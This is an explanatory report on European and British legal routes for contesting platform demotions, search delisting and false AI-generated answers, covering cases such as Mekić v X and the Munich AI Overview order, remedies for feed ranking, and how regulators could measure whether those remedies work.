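1. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post as illegal or against its rules must send the author a statement of reasons. Restrictions include making a post less visible. The statement must explain what the platform did, on what grounds, and how to appeal.
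2. Under Article 20, the author has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not leave the decision on the complaint to software alone.
3. Under Article 21, the author can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The author can also go to court.

Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, tested the first of these duties against X. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) recounts that in autumn 2023 Mekić criticised a proposed EU law on detecting images of child abuse. Other users then told him they had trouble finding his account. X's software had linked his posts to child exploitation and dropped the account from search suggestions. X answered his emails after a month with a general policy statement. In January 2024 its lawyers confirmed the restriction and said X had lifted it.

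In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Mekić. X had argued that appearing in searches was not an essential part of its service, but the judge pointed out that Mekić's 20,000 followers were a small fraction of X's 64 million users, so it mattered that everyone else could find him. X had also argued that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate, but Article 17 contains no such general exception. The court awarded Mekić $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the period of the restriction. Leiden University (2025) reports that in a separate case the court ordered X to disclose how it had processed his personal data, and that X appealed.

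Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, won €27,279 from Meta for limiting his visibility without disclosing it. The award relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because the events predated the Digital Services Act.

Mekić's demotion was easier to demonstrate than most, because anyone can check whether an account appears in a search by typing its name. Leerssen notes that a demotion in a feed is much harder to demonstrate.

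Article 17 also does not apply to a post that only scores low, but a low score can be hard to tell from a demotion. A platform might train a classifier to recognise "low-quality news" and subtract points from any post the classifier flags. A newspaper whose posts were flagged would call this an undisclosed penalty, and the platform could call it one ranking signal among many. Only someone with access to the system could tell how the classifier works and whether it enforces a rule.

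### What dispute bodies have achieved

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) is the fullest account of the third step. The centre handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and charges users nothing. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions.

In 7,378 of those decisions (72 percent), the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. Reviewers saw the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59 percent. Because people mostly dispute decisions they think are mistaken, this figure does not show how often platforms are wrong overall. Including the defaults would give users a success rate of 88 percent, which would be even more misleading because reviewers never saw the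 content in those cases.

The centre's decisions don't bind platforms. Platforms must engage in good faith, but they don't consistently report whether they have carried out a decision. Decisions take 65 days on average, and by then a warning about lead in the water has lost much of its value.

The centre began accepting disputes about demoted posts only in March 2026, so readers can learn almost nothing from these figures about how such cases end. Its reviewers judge whether a platform followed its own policies, so a newspaper could win by showing that the platform had misapplied a spam rule, but not by arguing that the feed should rank local news higher.

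Factual disputes may be especially hard for such a body. Reviewers disagreed with platforms in 70 percent of cases about alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, but in only 31 percent of those about misinformation, possibly because a reviewer can check a slur against a written rule but needs evidence about the water to judge a claim about lead in it.

### Meta's new complaint forms

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. A year earlier, it had provisionally found that people appealing against Facebook's and Instagram's decisions could not explain their case or supply evidence. Meta now has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. It will also let users reach its form for reporting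 illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

The newspaper's evidence makes a reviewer more likely to correct a mistake, but only if somebody reads it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), quotes Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the attachments and how much of the work it will automate. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

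The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case was not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. The commitments also don't help authors who never learn of a demotion. The Commission still has an open investigation into how Meta treats the visibility of political content, which is closer to that problem.

### Removing a link from searches for a name

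People named in search results have the most complete route to contest them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Mario Costeja González, after searches for his name kept returning 1998 newspaper notices about an auction of his property to recover debts. The court held that a search engine must, on request, stop showing links in searches for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, unless the public interest outweighs the person's privacy. The notices stayed on the newspaper's website, and people could still find them using other search terms.

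This right to delisting is now part of the GDPR. A person can find the problem by searching for their own name and reading the page that causes it. If the search engine refuses to delist the page, they can turn to a data protection authority or a court. In 2022 the Court of Justice added that someone who calls a page false must supply evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate, and that the search engine need not investigate on its own. The right belongs only to individuals, so the water company could not use it against the lead-pipe story, but a manager named in the story could try.

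### False answers about people and companies

The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and noyb, an Austrian privacy group, has tried to apply this right to chatbots. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons, but had named his home town correctly. Regulators had not decided either complaint by mid-2025.

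Companies have to rely on other law, usually defamation. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, began losing contracts in late 2024. Former customers explained that Google's search results described a settlement with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No such case existed. The company tried Google's correction tools without success, Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* reports, and sued in March 2025. It alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, and that one customer cancelled a contract worth $150,000.

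The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge sent the libel suit back to a Minnesota state court because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court. The ruling did not address whether Google is liable.

In a second American case, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault allegations against him and a criminal record. The Delaware Superior Court refused in July to dismiss the suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true, and Google had conceded, for this motion only, that an AI answer can be defamatory. The allegation that Google's AI "admitted" having given false statements to 2,843,917 users deserves particular caution, because a chatbot can invent such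 a figure too.

Starbuck says he first alerted Google in December 2023, and the 22 statements he is suing over date from August to October 2025. His warnings did not stop the answers, but they could matter at trial. Under American law, a public figure suing for defamation must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and a record of complaints is evidence of what Google knew.

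Google's search box suggested searching for a publisher in Munich, Germany, together with the word for "scam". The publisher found that this search produced an AI Overview beginning with "Yes". The overview confused the publisher with unrelated companies and accused it of subscription traps. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and Google directed them to an online form, which they filled in. They saw a similar overview on 10 February, and Google asked them for more information on 24 February.

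On 28 May the city's regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim order forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, so Google could not rely on the protections for hosts and search engines. The judges' most persuasive reason was that otherwise nobody would answer for a false claim that takes some checking to disprove. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because none of them had made the accusation, and Google would only have had to act on obvious violations.

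Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the overview made sense on its own, gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link. In Illinois, Google similarly argues that its disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). Evidence that people rarely open the pages cited in these summaries weakens the argument.

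The Munich order is provisional. techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to appeal and regards the case as one of narrow, specific errors.

### Why a model is harder to correct than an index

A search engine stores a link as an entry in an index and can suppress that entry in searches for a particular person's name. A language model has no entry for the person. It produces a false statement from numbers adjusted during training, passages the service has just retrieved, or both, and the wording of the question can change the answer.

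If a chatbot's false claim about a person comes from a retrieved page, the company can exclude that page. If it comes from training, the company can train the model further, which may alter unrelated answers. The company can also block the claim or the person's name with a filter. Filtering the name may block accurate answers, including those about other people who share it, and filtering one sentence may miss the same claim in different words.

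Complainants also can't easily confirm that a correction has worked. In the Munich case, the overview had changed before the ruling, and a newer version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still issued the order because Google had made no binding promise and could not rule out that the old claims would return.

Repeated testing can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. Suppose the complainant asks the same question 300 times and never sees the false claim. If the claim appeared in 1 percent of answers, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The complainant can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. But if 50,000 people ask that question, a rate just under 1 percent would still give nearly 500 of them the false answer.

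### Publishers that a service never selects

The rights described so far depend on an identifiable act, such as a restriction, a link or a false sentence, but omission often involves no such act. A feed leaves out nearly everything, and nobody specifically decided to exclude the lead-pipe story. If the newspaper demanded a reason, the platform could truthfully answer that other posts scored higher, and it could give the same answer to every other publisher whose posts were left out.

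Search offers less recourse, because the DSA's duties to give reasons and hear complaints apply to services that host users' posts and do not normally help a website that drops in a search ranking. If a chatbot leaves out the residents' group, the group cannot sue for defamation, because the answer contains nothing false about it. The resident cannot complain either, because they never learn that the story exists.

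Ohio tried to avoid individual decisions by having Google Search declared a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve everyone on equal terms. A state appeals court rejected this in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio’s Attempt to Strictly Regulate Search Function* (2026). Even a win would have left the main difficulty of applying equal terms to search results, which is that only one page can come first.

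### Challenges by groups

A representative body can challenge a design that affects everyone, without pointing to any one decision. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, did this in 2025 when it sued Meta over the feed settings on Facebook and Instagram and won a court order. PYMNTS describes the case as the first successful collective civil claim under the DSA in the Netherlands. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely upheld the order in March 2026 (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*). By then Meta had dropped its more fundamental objections, so the appeal mainly concerned urgency and penalties.

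The case suited a collective claim because anyone could open the app and see how the settings worked, whereas a claim that a feed neglects local news needs statistics. Suppose 40 local newspapers each pair one of their stories with a national outlet's story on the same subject, posted on the same day by an account of similar size. If the feed and the audience treated both kinds alike, each story would have an even chance of reaching the larger share of its account's followers. A single newspaper's loss therefore proves nothing. But if the national outlets win 29 of the 40 comparisons, chance is a poor explanation, because it would give them 29 or more wins only about 0.3 percent of the time.

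Civil society groups already collect cases in this way. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought Appeals Centre Europe more than 1,000 disputes in which reviewers saw the content, and the reviewers disagreed with the platforms in 68 percent of them. The centre submitted examples to the Commission and the national regulators for their report on systemic risks. These examples may prove more useful than the individual rulings, since the centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Because the groups chose which posts to dispute, the 68 percent can show that a problem recurs but not how common it is, and the cases cover only posts that people could see.

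Even a clear statistical gap does not establish its cause, since readers might prefer the national outlets. Some reformers would therefore shift the burden of proof, so that once a group has shown an unexplained gap, the company must account for it. EU discrimination law does this because employers hold the records that would explain a hiring decision, as platforms do for rankings. The Munich court applied a narrower version. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The publisher had to disprove the claim that it worked with a debt collection firm, because that claim was not damaging in itself, and it lost on that point.

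For rankings, shifting the full burden of proof to the company would go too far. If 100 groups of publishers tested a feed that treated them all alike, about five would find a statistically significant gap by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. A company might also rank groups evenly to avoid lawsuits, regardless of what its users wanted to read. A better rule would require the company to hand over its records of how it gathered and ranked the stories, but leave the group to prove that the ranking was unlawful.

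Citizens' panels would involve people who have no complaint of their own. A regulator could choose residents at random, show them what a feed included and left out, and ask whether the balance is acceptable. Meta tried something similar in 2022, when it consulted about 6,000 people in 32 countries on bullying in virtual reality, but it chose the subject and could ignore the result. A panel is well suited to deciding how much local news a feed should carry, but poorly suited to settling factual questions such as how much lead is in the water. It can also discuss an omission only after someone else has found it.

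### Cost, volume and the burying of true information

Notifying every author of every low ranking is impractical. If users opened X's feed 10 million times and looked at 20 of the roughly 1,700 posts gathered each time, X would have to send about 16.8 billion notices. A monthly summary for each publisher would require far fewer. It could include how often the software gathered the publisher's posts and how often it showed them, next to the average for similar accounts. The publisher would then at least know whether it had reason to ask about its ranking.

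Deliberate demotions are easier to explain, but critics object to that requirement too. Techdirt, a technology blog, argued after the Mekić ruling that sites must now explain themselves to trolls, and that the law seems to forbid quietly restricting a malicious user. Leerssen accepts that giving reasons is expensive and can help spammers evade moderation, but considers excessive transparency a distant problem while platforms widely neglect their duty to explain. Appeals Centre Europe's caseload supports this view. Platforms prevented review in most of its decisions by failing to hand over content, and 24,000 disputes in a year is few for six platforms of this size.

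A more serious danger is that people will use complaints to hide the truth. In 2023 journalists revealed that Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm, had removed unwelcome articles for its clients by filing false copyright claims. The manager named in the lead-pipe story might ask Google to delist it as out of date. The water company might dispute an accurate AI Overview about the pipes, and under the Munich rule Google would have to prove the damaging claims or risk an order against it. Dropping the overview, or leaving the pipes out of it, would be cheaper than investigating the complaint.

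The newspaper could defend its story if Google told it about the request, but privacy law may prevent this. Sweden's data protection authority fined Google in 2020, partly for routinely telling website owners which links it had delisted, because an owner can often guess who complained. A court later reduced the fine. One compromise would be for an independent reviewer to contact the publisher, without naming the complainant, whenever a request concerns recent reporting on public health or public money. The DSA already requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints before suspending the handling of their complaints for a reasonable period, but search engines have no equivalent duty for delisting requests.

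## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

Suppose a regulator finds that a feed unlawfully ranks local reporting low across a region. A fine would punish the company but leave the ranking as it was, so the regulator also has to decide what should change. The options differ in who selects the content afterwards.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed without profiling | Ranking, for users who choose it | Lost advertising income | Few people choose it |
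| Limits on autoplay, scrolling or repetition | How much people see, or how often a theme recurs | Some convenience for users | Users dismiss weak limits |
| Ranking for agreement | Which items rise | Ratings from all sides | Slow, and unwelcome facts stay low |
| Third-party feeds | Who does the ranking | Data access and funding for outsiders | Most people keep the default |
| Competition duties | How a service treats businesses | Compliance work | Businesses gain but readers learn no more |
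| Public search index | What new search engines can search | Years of public money | Few people use it |

### Letting users switch off profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large services to offer a feed without profiling but does not specify how that feed should choose posts. Facebook's alternative shows recent posts from accounts the user follows, while TikTok's shows videos that are popular in the user's region and worldwide. Neither would necessarily help the resident of the town with lead pipes. Facebook's shows the newspaper's story only to people who already follow someone who shared it, and a story about six streets is unlikely to be popular worldwide.

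There are few public figures on how many people use these options. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the European Commission was still inviting bids for research into how often users switch to a feed without profiling. In the 2023 American experiment, 24 percent of X users were already on the chronological feed. This is only a rough guide, because X shows its two feeds side by side at the top of the screen, and use is probably lower where people have to search for the setting.

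Bits of Freedom's case against Meta concerned such obstacles. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user closed them. Bits of Freedom (2025) adds that Meta hid the alternative behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages.

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice when they move to another section or reopen the app, and to make the option easy to reach wherever it was not. Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. An interim ruling gave Meta until the end of the year, so the changes came too late for the Dutch election on 29 October, which had made the case urgent. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026.

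The penalty for ignoring the order was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. In March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal doubled the maximum to €10 million because Meta would have reached the old limit after only 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Even the new maximum is less than an hour of Meta's worldwide revenue, so compliance depends partly on Meta not wanting to defy a court.

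Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. Meta has also said it will contest the alleged breach in separate proceedings. Fabbri expects that a win for Meta could bring back the version used in the rest of the EU. The order left some obstacles in place. The appeal court did not consider the lost features, because Bits of Freedom had not included them in its claim. The court also found it plausible that Instagram users understand a small downward arrow as a menu. Asking a few hundred people to find the chronological feed would have tested this better.

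A persistent setting lets people who want the alternative feed keep it, but does not improve the information in that feed. In the 2020 Meta experiment, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the default feed. The remedy is therefore well suited to protecting people from unwanted profiling, but not to getting a neglected story to those who never change a setting.

### Limits on scrolling, autoplay and repetition

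Design limits can affect people who never open a settings menu. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations as features that encourage compulsive use. Its preliminary findings were that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, that its parental controls required time and skill from parents, and that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night.

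The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Meta on 10 July. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make recommendations less dependent on engagement, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Both companies can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

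There is some evidence that defaults work better than reminders. Internal TikTok documents, which became public in 2024 through an American lawsuit, describe a test of a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes. Teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or just over 1 percent. By contrast, when researchers at the University of Chicago had some of 76 Netflix users turn autoplay off, those users watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The study was small, and because it looked at long programmes, it is only indirect evidence about feeds of short videos.

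These limits reduce how much people see without changing what the software selects. A resident who stops after five posts instead of twenty misses a water story ranked twentieth. A regulator concerned with public knowledge would therefore need to pair a limit on scrolling with a change to the ranking.

A limit on repetition does change the selection. The software labels each video's theme and ranks a video lower once its theme has filled a set share of the feed. The Commission's November case against TikTok concerns the failure of such a safeguard. A cap on every theme would be too broad, because during a contamination scare a resident may have good reason to watch many videos about lead. A better rule would cap only themes where there is evidence that repetition does harm, and let users lift the cap for a subject they search for.

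Critics object to the legal basis as well as the evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Meta findings contestable and describes the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. TikTok rejected the February findings as "categorically false". Edward Taelman, a lawyer quoted in *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*, said the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less attractive app.

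### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed extending such rules well beyond the largest platforms through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law covering autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the Commission's recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act. If adopted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

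The proposal is weaker than what the Commission wants from Meta. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that Article 17 mostly requires companies to let users turn the features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and users' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital-rights network EDRi, expects a repeat of cookie banners, in which inconvenient controls frustrate people and their frustration becomes an argument against the law.

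The comparison is persuasive because people dismissed TikTok's tools so easily. The proposal does include a partial safeguard in Article 29, which bans conduct, including interface design, that undermines these duties (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A switch that kept turning itself back on would probably breach the article, but a working switch that nobody looks for probably would not.

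Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted addictive features turned off by default. This is weak evidence of public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and the figure leaves out those who opposed action.

Regulators don't need a diagnosis of addiction if they measure something narrower than time spent, such as how often people stay on a platform longer than they intended, and whether they do so less when autoplay is off. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank whose funders include large technology companies, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that rules against "excessive" use could as easily apply to books or television. It is right that time spent does not prove addiction.

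### Ranking for agreement across groups

X's Community Notes is the largest working example of bridging. Its published software fits a statistical model to the ratings. In simplified form, this is

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If one side rates a note 0.9 and the other rates it 0.1, the model gives the note a slant of 0.4 and a helpfulness of 0.1. If the sides rate it 0.85 and 0.75, the slant is 0.05 and the helpfulness is 0.4, which is about the level X requires before showing a note publicly.

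In a 2025 study of X, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated that notes cut further reposts of a misleading post by about 46 percent. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 12 percent, because many notes arrive after most of the sharing. If three quarters of the reposts happen before the note appears, a 46 percent cut in the remaining quarter removes about 12 percent of the total. Over 90 percent of proposed notes never reach the public, some because they are poor and others because too few people from both sides rate them.

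This is good evidence that corrections approved by both sides can slow a false post, but weaker evidence for ranking a whole feed in the same way. In the closest experiments on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts and Milli and colleagues used people's stated preferences, but neither study ranked posts by agreement. A regulator could reasonably ask a platform to test bridging on posts about a divisive local vote. It should not make bridging the only way for a post to become prominent, because true but unwelcome warnings can score low. In the United States, an order to use bridging would also face the free speech objections that courts have raised against other ranking rules.

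### Letting outsiders rank the feed

Middleware is third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content on a user's behalf. A Stanford University working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted the idea in 2020 as a way to reduce platforms' power over public debate without giving that power to the government.

Bluesky, a social network with over 40 million accounts, has offered something close to this since 2023. Anyone can build a custom feed. The builder's software reads the public stream of posts, selects and orders some of them, and sends the list to the Bluesky app to display. The town library could publish a feed of posts from the newspaper, the water company and the residents' group, and a resident could add it with a couple of taps.

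Users have created tens of thousands of these feeds, so the technology works. But the number of feeds is a poor measure of what people see, because many users may never leave the app's default feeds. A single outside tool, Skyfeed, hosted most custom feeds in 2024, so its failure or a change in its rules could affect thousands of feeds at once. Somebody also has to pay for ranking, and a feed builder who sells placement has the same conflict of interest as a platform.

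Facebook would be harder to open to middleware, because many of its posts are meant only for friends. If the resident lets an outside service read the feed, it will see posts by friends who have not agreed to this, and a careless service could repeat the Cambridge Analytica leak. Limiting middleware to public posts, or running it on the user's own device, would reduce this danger.

Developers also need protection from lawsuits. In 2021 Facebook threatened legal action against Louis Barclay, who had made a browser extension that let people empty their feeds by unfollowing everyone at once. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, asked an American court in 2024 to confirm that a similar tool would be lawful. The judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool.

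### Rules against favouring a company's own services

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers from favouring their own products (self-preferencing) in crawling and indexing as well as ranking. Franck and Peitz add that the Act's anti-circumvention rule, Article 13, can apply to the design of a recommender system. A search engine might therefore be unable to escape the ban by renaming or moving its own news box.

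Legislators wanted a rule set in advance because of experience under older competition law. The Commission opened its case about Google's comparison-shopping service in 2010, fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and won the final appeal only in September 2024. Google's remedy let rival shopping services bid for places in the box it had kept for itself. Rivals complained that they now had to pay for traffic they should have received on merit. In March 2025 the Commission preliminarily found under the Digital Markets Act that Google Search still favoured Google's own services.

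### Britain's requirements for Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than a ban on self-preferencing. Its fair ranking requirement applies to ordinary results in Google Search and to the sources shown in AI answers. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, requires "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has a contract with it, has exercised legal rights against it or has kept its content out of AI answers. The duty takes effect on 17 December 2026, so nobody can measure its results yet.

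Google must also give public notice of major ranking changes, at least 30 business days ahead if publishers can adapt to the change and 15 if they cannot. If at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days that a change is harming a British market, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Brands count separately even if one company owns them all, so a chain with 50 local titles could reach the threshold alone, while an independent newspaper would need 49 others to complain too. Publishers can use an outside dispute service if Google's staff have removed them from the index.

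The CMA dropped a proposal for an independent audit of Google's starting position. Google had objected to the cost. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) replaces the audit with Google's own implementation plan and compliance reports, which are due every six months at first and then yearly if there are no problems. The CMA calculated that the value of Google's search service would need to rise by less than 0.01 percent to outweigh the costs. This shows that the costs are small relative to Google Search, but not that the benefits will follow. Without an independent baseline, it will also be harder to tell later whether rankings became fairer.

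A second requirement, imposed on 3 June, lets publishers withhold their content from AI features in search. Google may not rank their pages lower in ordinary results if they do. It must also attribute content clearly and give publishers figures on how people engage with it in AI answers. The CMA expects the requirement to strengthen news organisations' position when they negotiate payment. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA controls for individual pages were feasible but would take nine months.

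This protects publishers more clearly than it protects readers. Suppose Google retrieves eight passages about the town's water. Five mention lead pipes, and four of those five come from newspapers. If the newspapers withdraw, only one of the remaining four passages mentions the pipes, and the answer may rely mostly on the water company. An overseer should therefore record which sources disappear from answers as well as how many publishers use the controls.

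The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre on technology policy, objected to the CMA's proposals because they left the causes of Google's market power in place. The objection is sound if the aim is to create rivals. A newspaper can still benefit from fair treatment and early notice while Google remains dominant, but it has no comparable alternative if Google ranks it low under lawful criteria.

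### A publicly funded search index

A public index of the web could make it easier to start a rival search engine. A public body would crawl the web and maintain the index, and universities, companies or libraries would build their own search engines on it, each with its own ranking. The newspaper might then rank high on a library's search engine even if it ranked low on Google. A regulator cannot order a company to provide this, so a government would have to fund it.

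OpenWebSearch.eu, a group of European research institutions, began building such an index in 2022 with about €8.5 million from the EU and opened a pilot in 2025. That funding is enough for research but far too little to compete with Google. An earlier Franco-German project, Quaero, began in 2005 amid talk of a European rival to Google. Germany left within two years, and France continued it as a research programme that never produced a widely used search engine.

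New engines also lack the record of clicks that helps Google improve its results. The Commission's July 2026 decision on Google's search data could narrow that gap if the data is shared in a way that protects searchers' privacy. A public index would also need protection from its funders, because a government could pressure the operator to remove a site that embarrasses it. The operator could publish every removal and its legal basis so that outsiders could compare the index with the web.

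### Measuring what people saw

An order needs a measurable outcome, but companies often measure something else. Isola observes that TikTok judges its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by their effect. The CMA received no proposals for specific ways to measure whether fair ranking works.

Suppose a platform with 10 million users adds a "more local news" button, and a million people press it. The company reports that number as a success, but local news rose only from 2.01 to 2.02 percent of the average user's feed. The people who pressed the button already liked local news, and its share of their feeds rose from 3.9 to 4.0 percent. For the other 9 million users, it stayed at 1.8 percent.

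The regulator should set the outcome and the threshold before the company acts. It might require local news's share of the posts people see to rise by at least 1 percentage point more than it would have without the remedy. To measure this, the company could introduce the new ranking in one region first and leave a similar region unchanged for a few weeks. Comparing results only before and after the change is not enough, because an event such as the contamination of a reservoir could raise interest in local news everywhere.

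| Share of local news in feeds | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the new ranking | 2.0% | 3.5% | +1.5 points |
| Comparison region | 2.1% | 2.9% | +0.8 points |

The estimated effect is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 points. With a simple before-and-after test, the estimate would have been 1.5 points and the remedy would have passed.

The uncertainty matters as well. If 200 volunteers in each region share their feeds, and the change varies between volunteers with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error is

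1.96 × 3 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.6 points

The effect could therefore be between about 0.1 and 1.3 points. The new ranking probably helped, but we can't tell from this test whether the effect reached the threshold. The order should specify in advance what happens if the result is inconclusive, for instance that the company must pay for a larger test. With 800 volunteers per region, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points.

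The comparison also assumes that the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A local scandal in one of them would make that assumption false. Assigning individual users at random is safer, and a company can do this by introducing the change to different people at different times.

Meta's delayed rollout in the Netherlands created an opportunity of this kind. About 4 percent of Facebook and Instagram users were due to keep the old design until mid-March 2026 while Meta fixed technical faults. If Meta chose them at random, comparing them with everyone else would show whether a lasting and visible option led more people to use the feed without profiling. The court's orders did not require Meta to report this comparison. A comparison with users in Belgium, who still had the old design, would be weaker. Google's advance notices of ranking changes in Britain will also let researchers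 record search results before and after a change.

The regulator also has to check whether the harm has moved. In the 2020 experiment, people given Instagram's chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so a drop in one company's figures may overstate the benefit. Harm can also move within a service, for example if a platform shows fewer dieting videos in its main feed but sends more notifications about them. Data from volunteers who share what they see across several apps can reveal both kinds of shift.

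The regulator should also repeat the measurement several months later, unannounced, in case the company has reversed the change.
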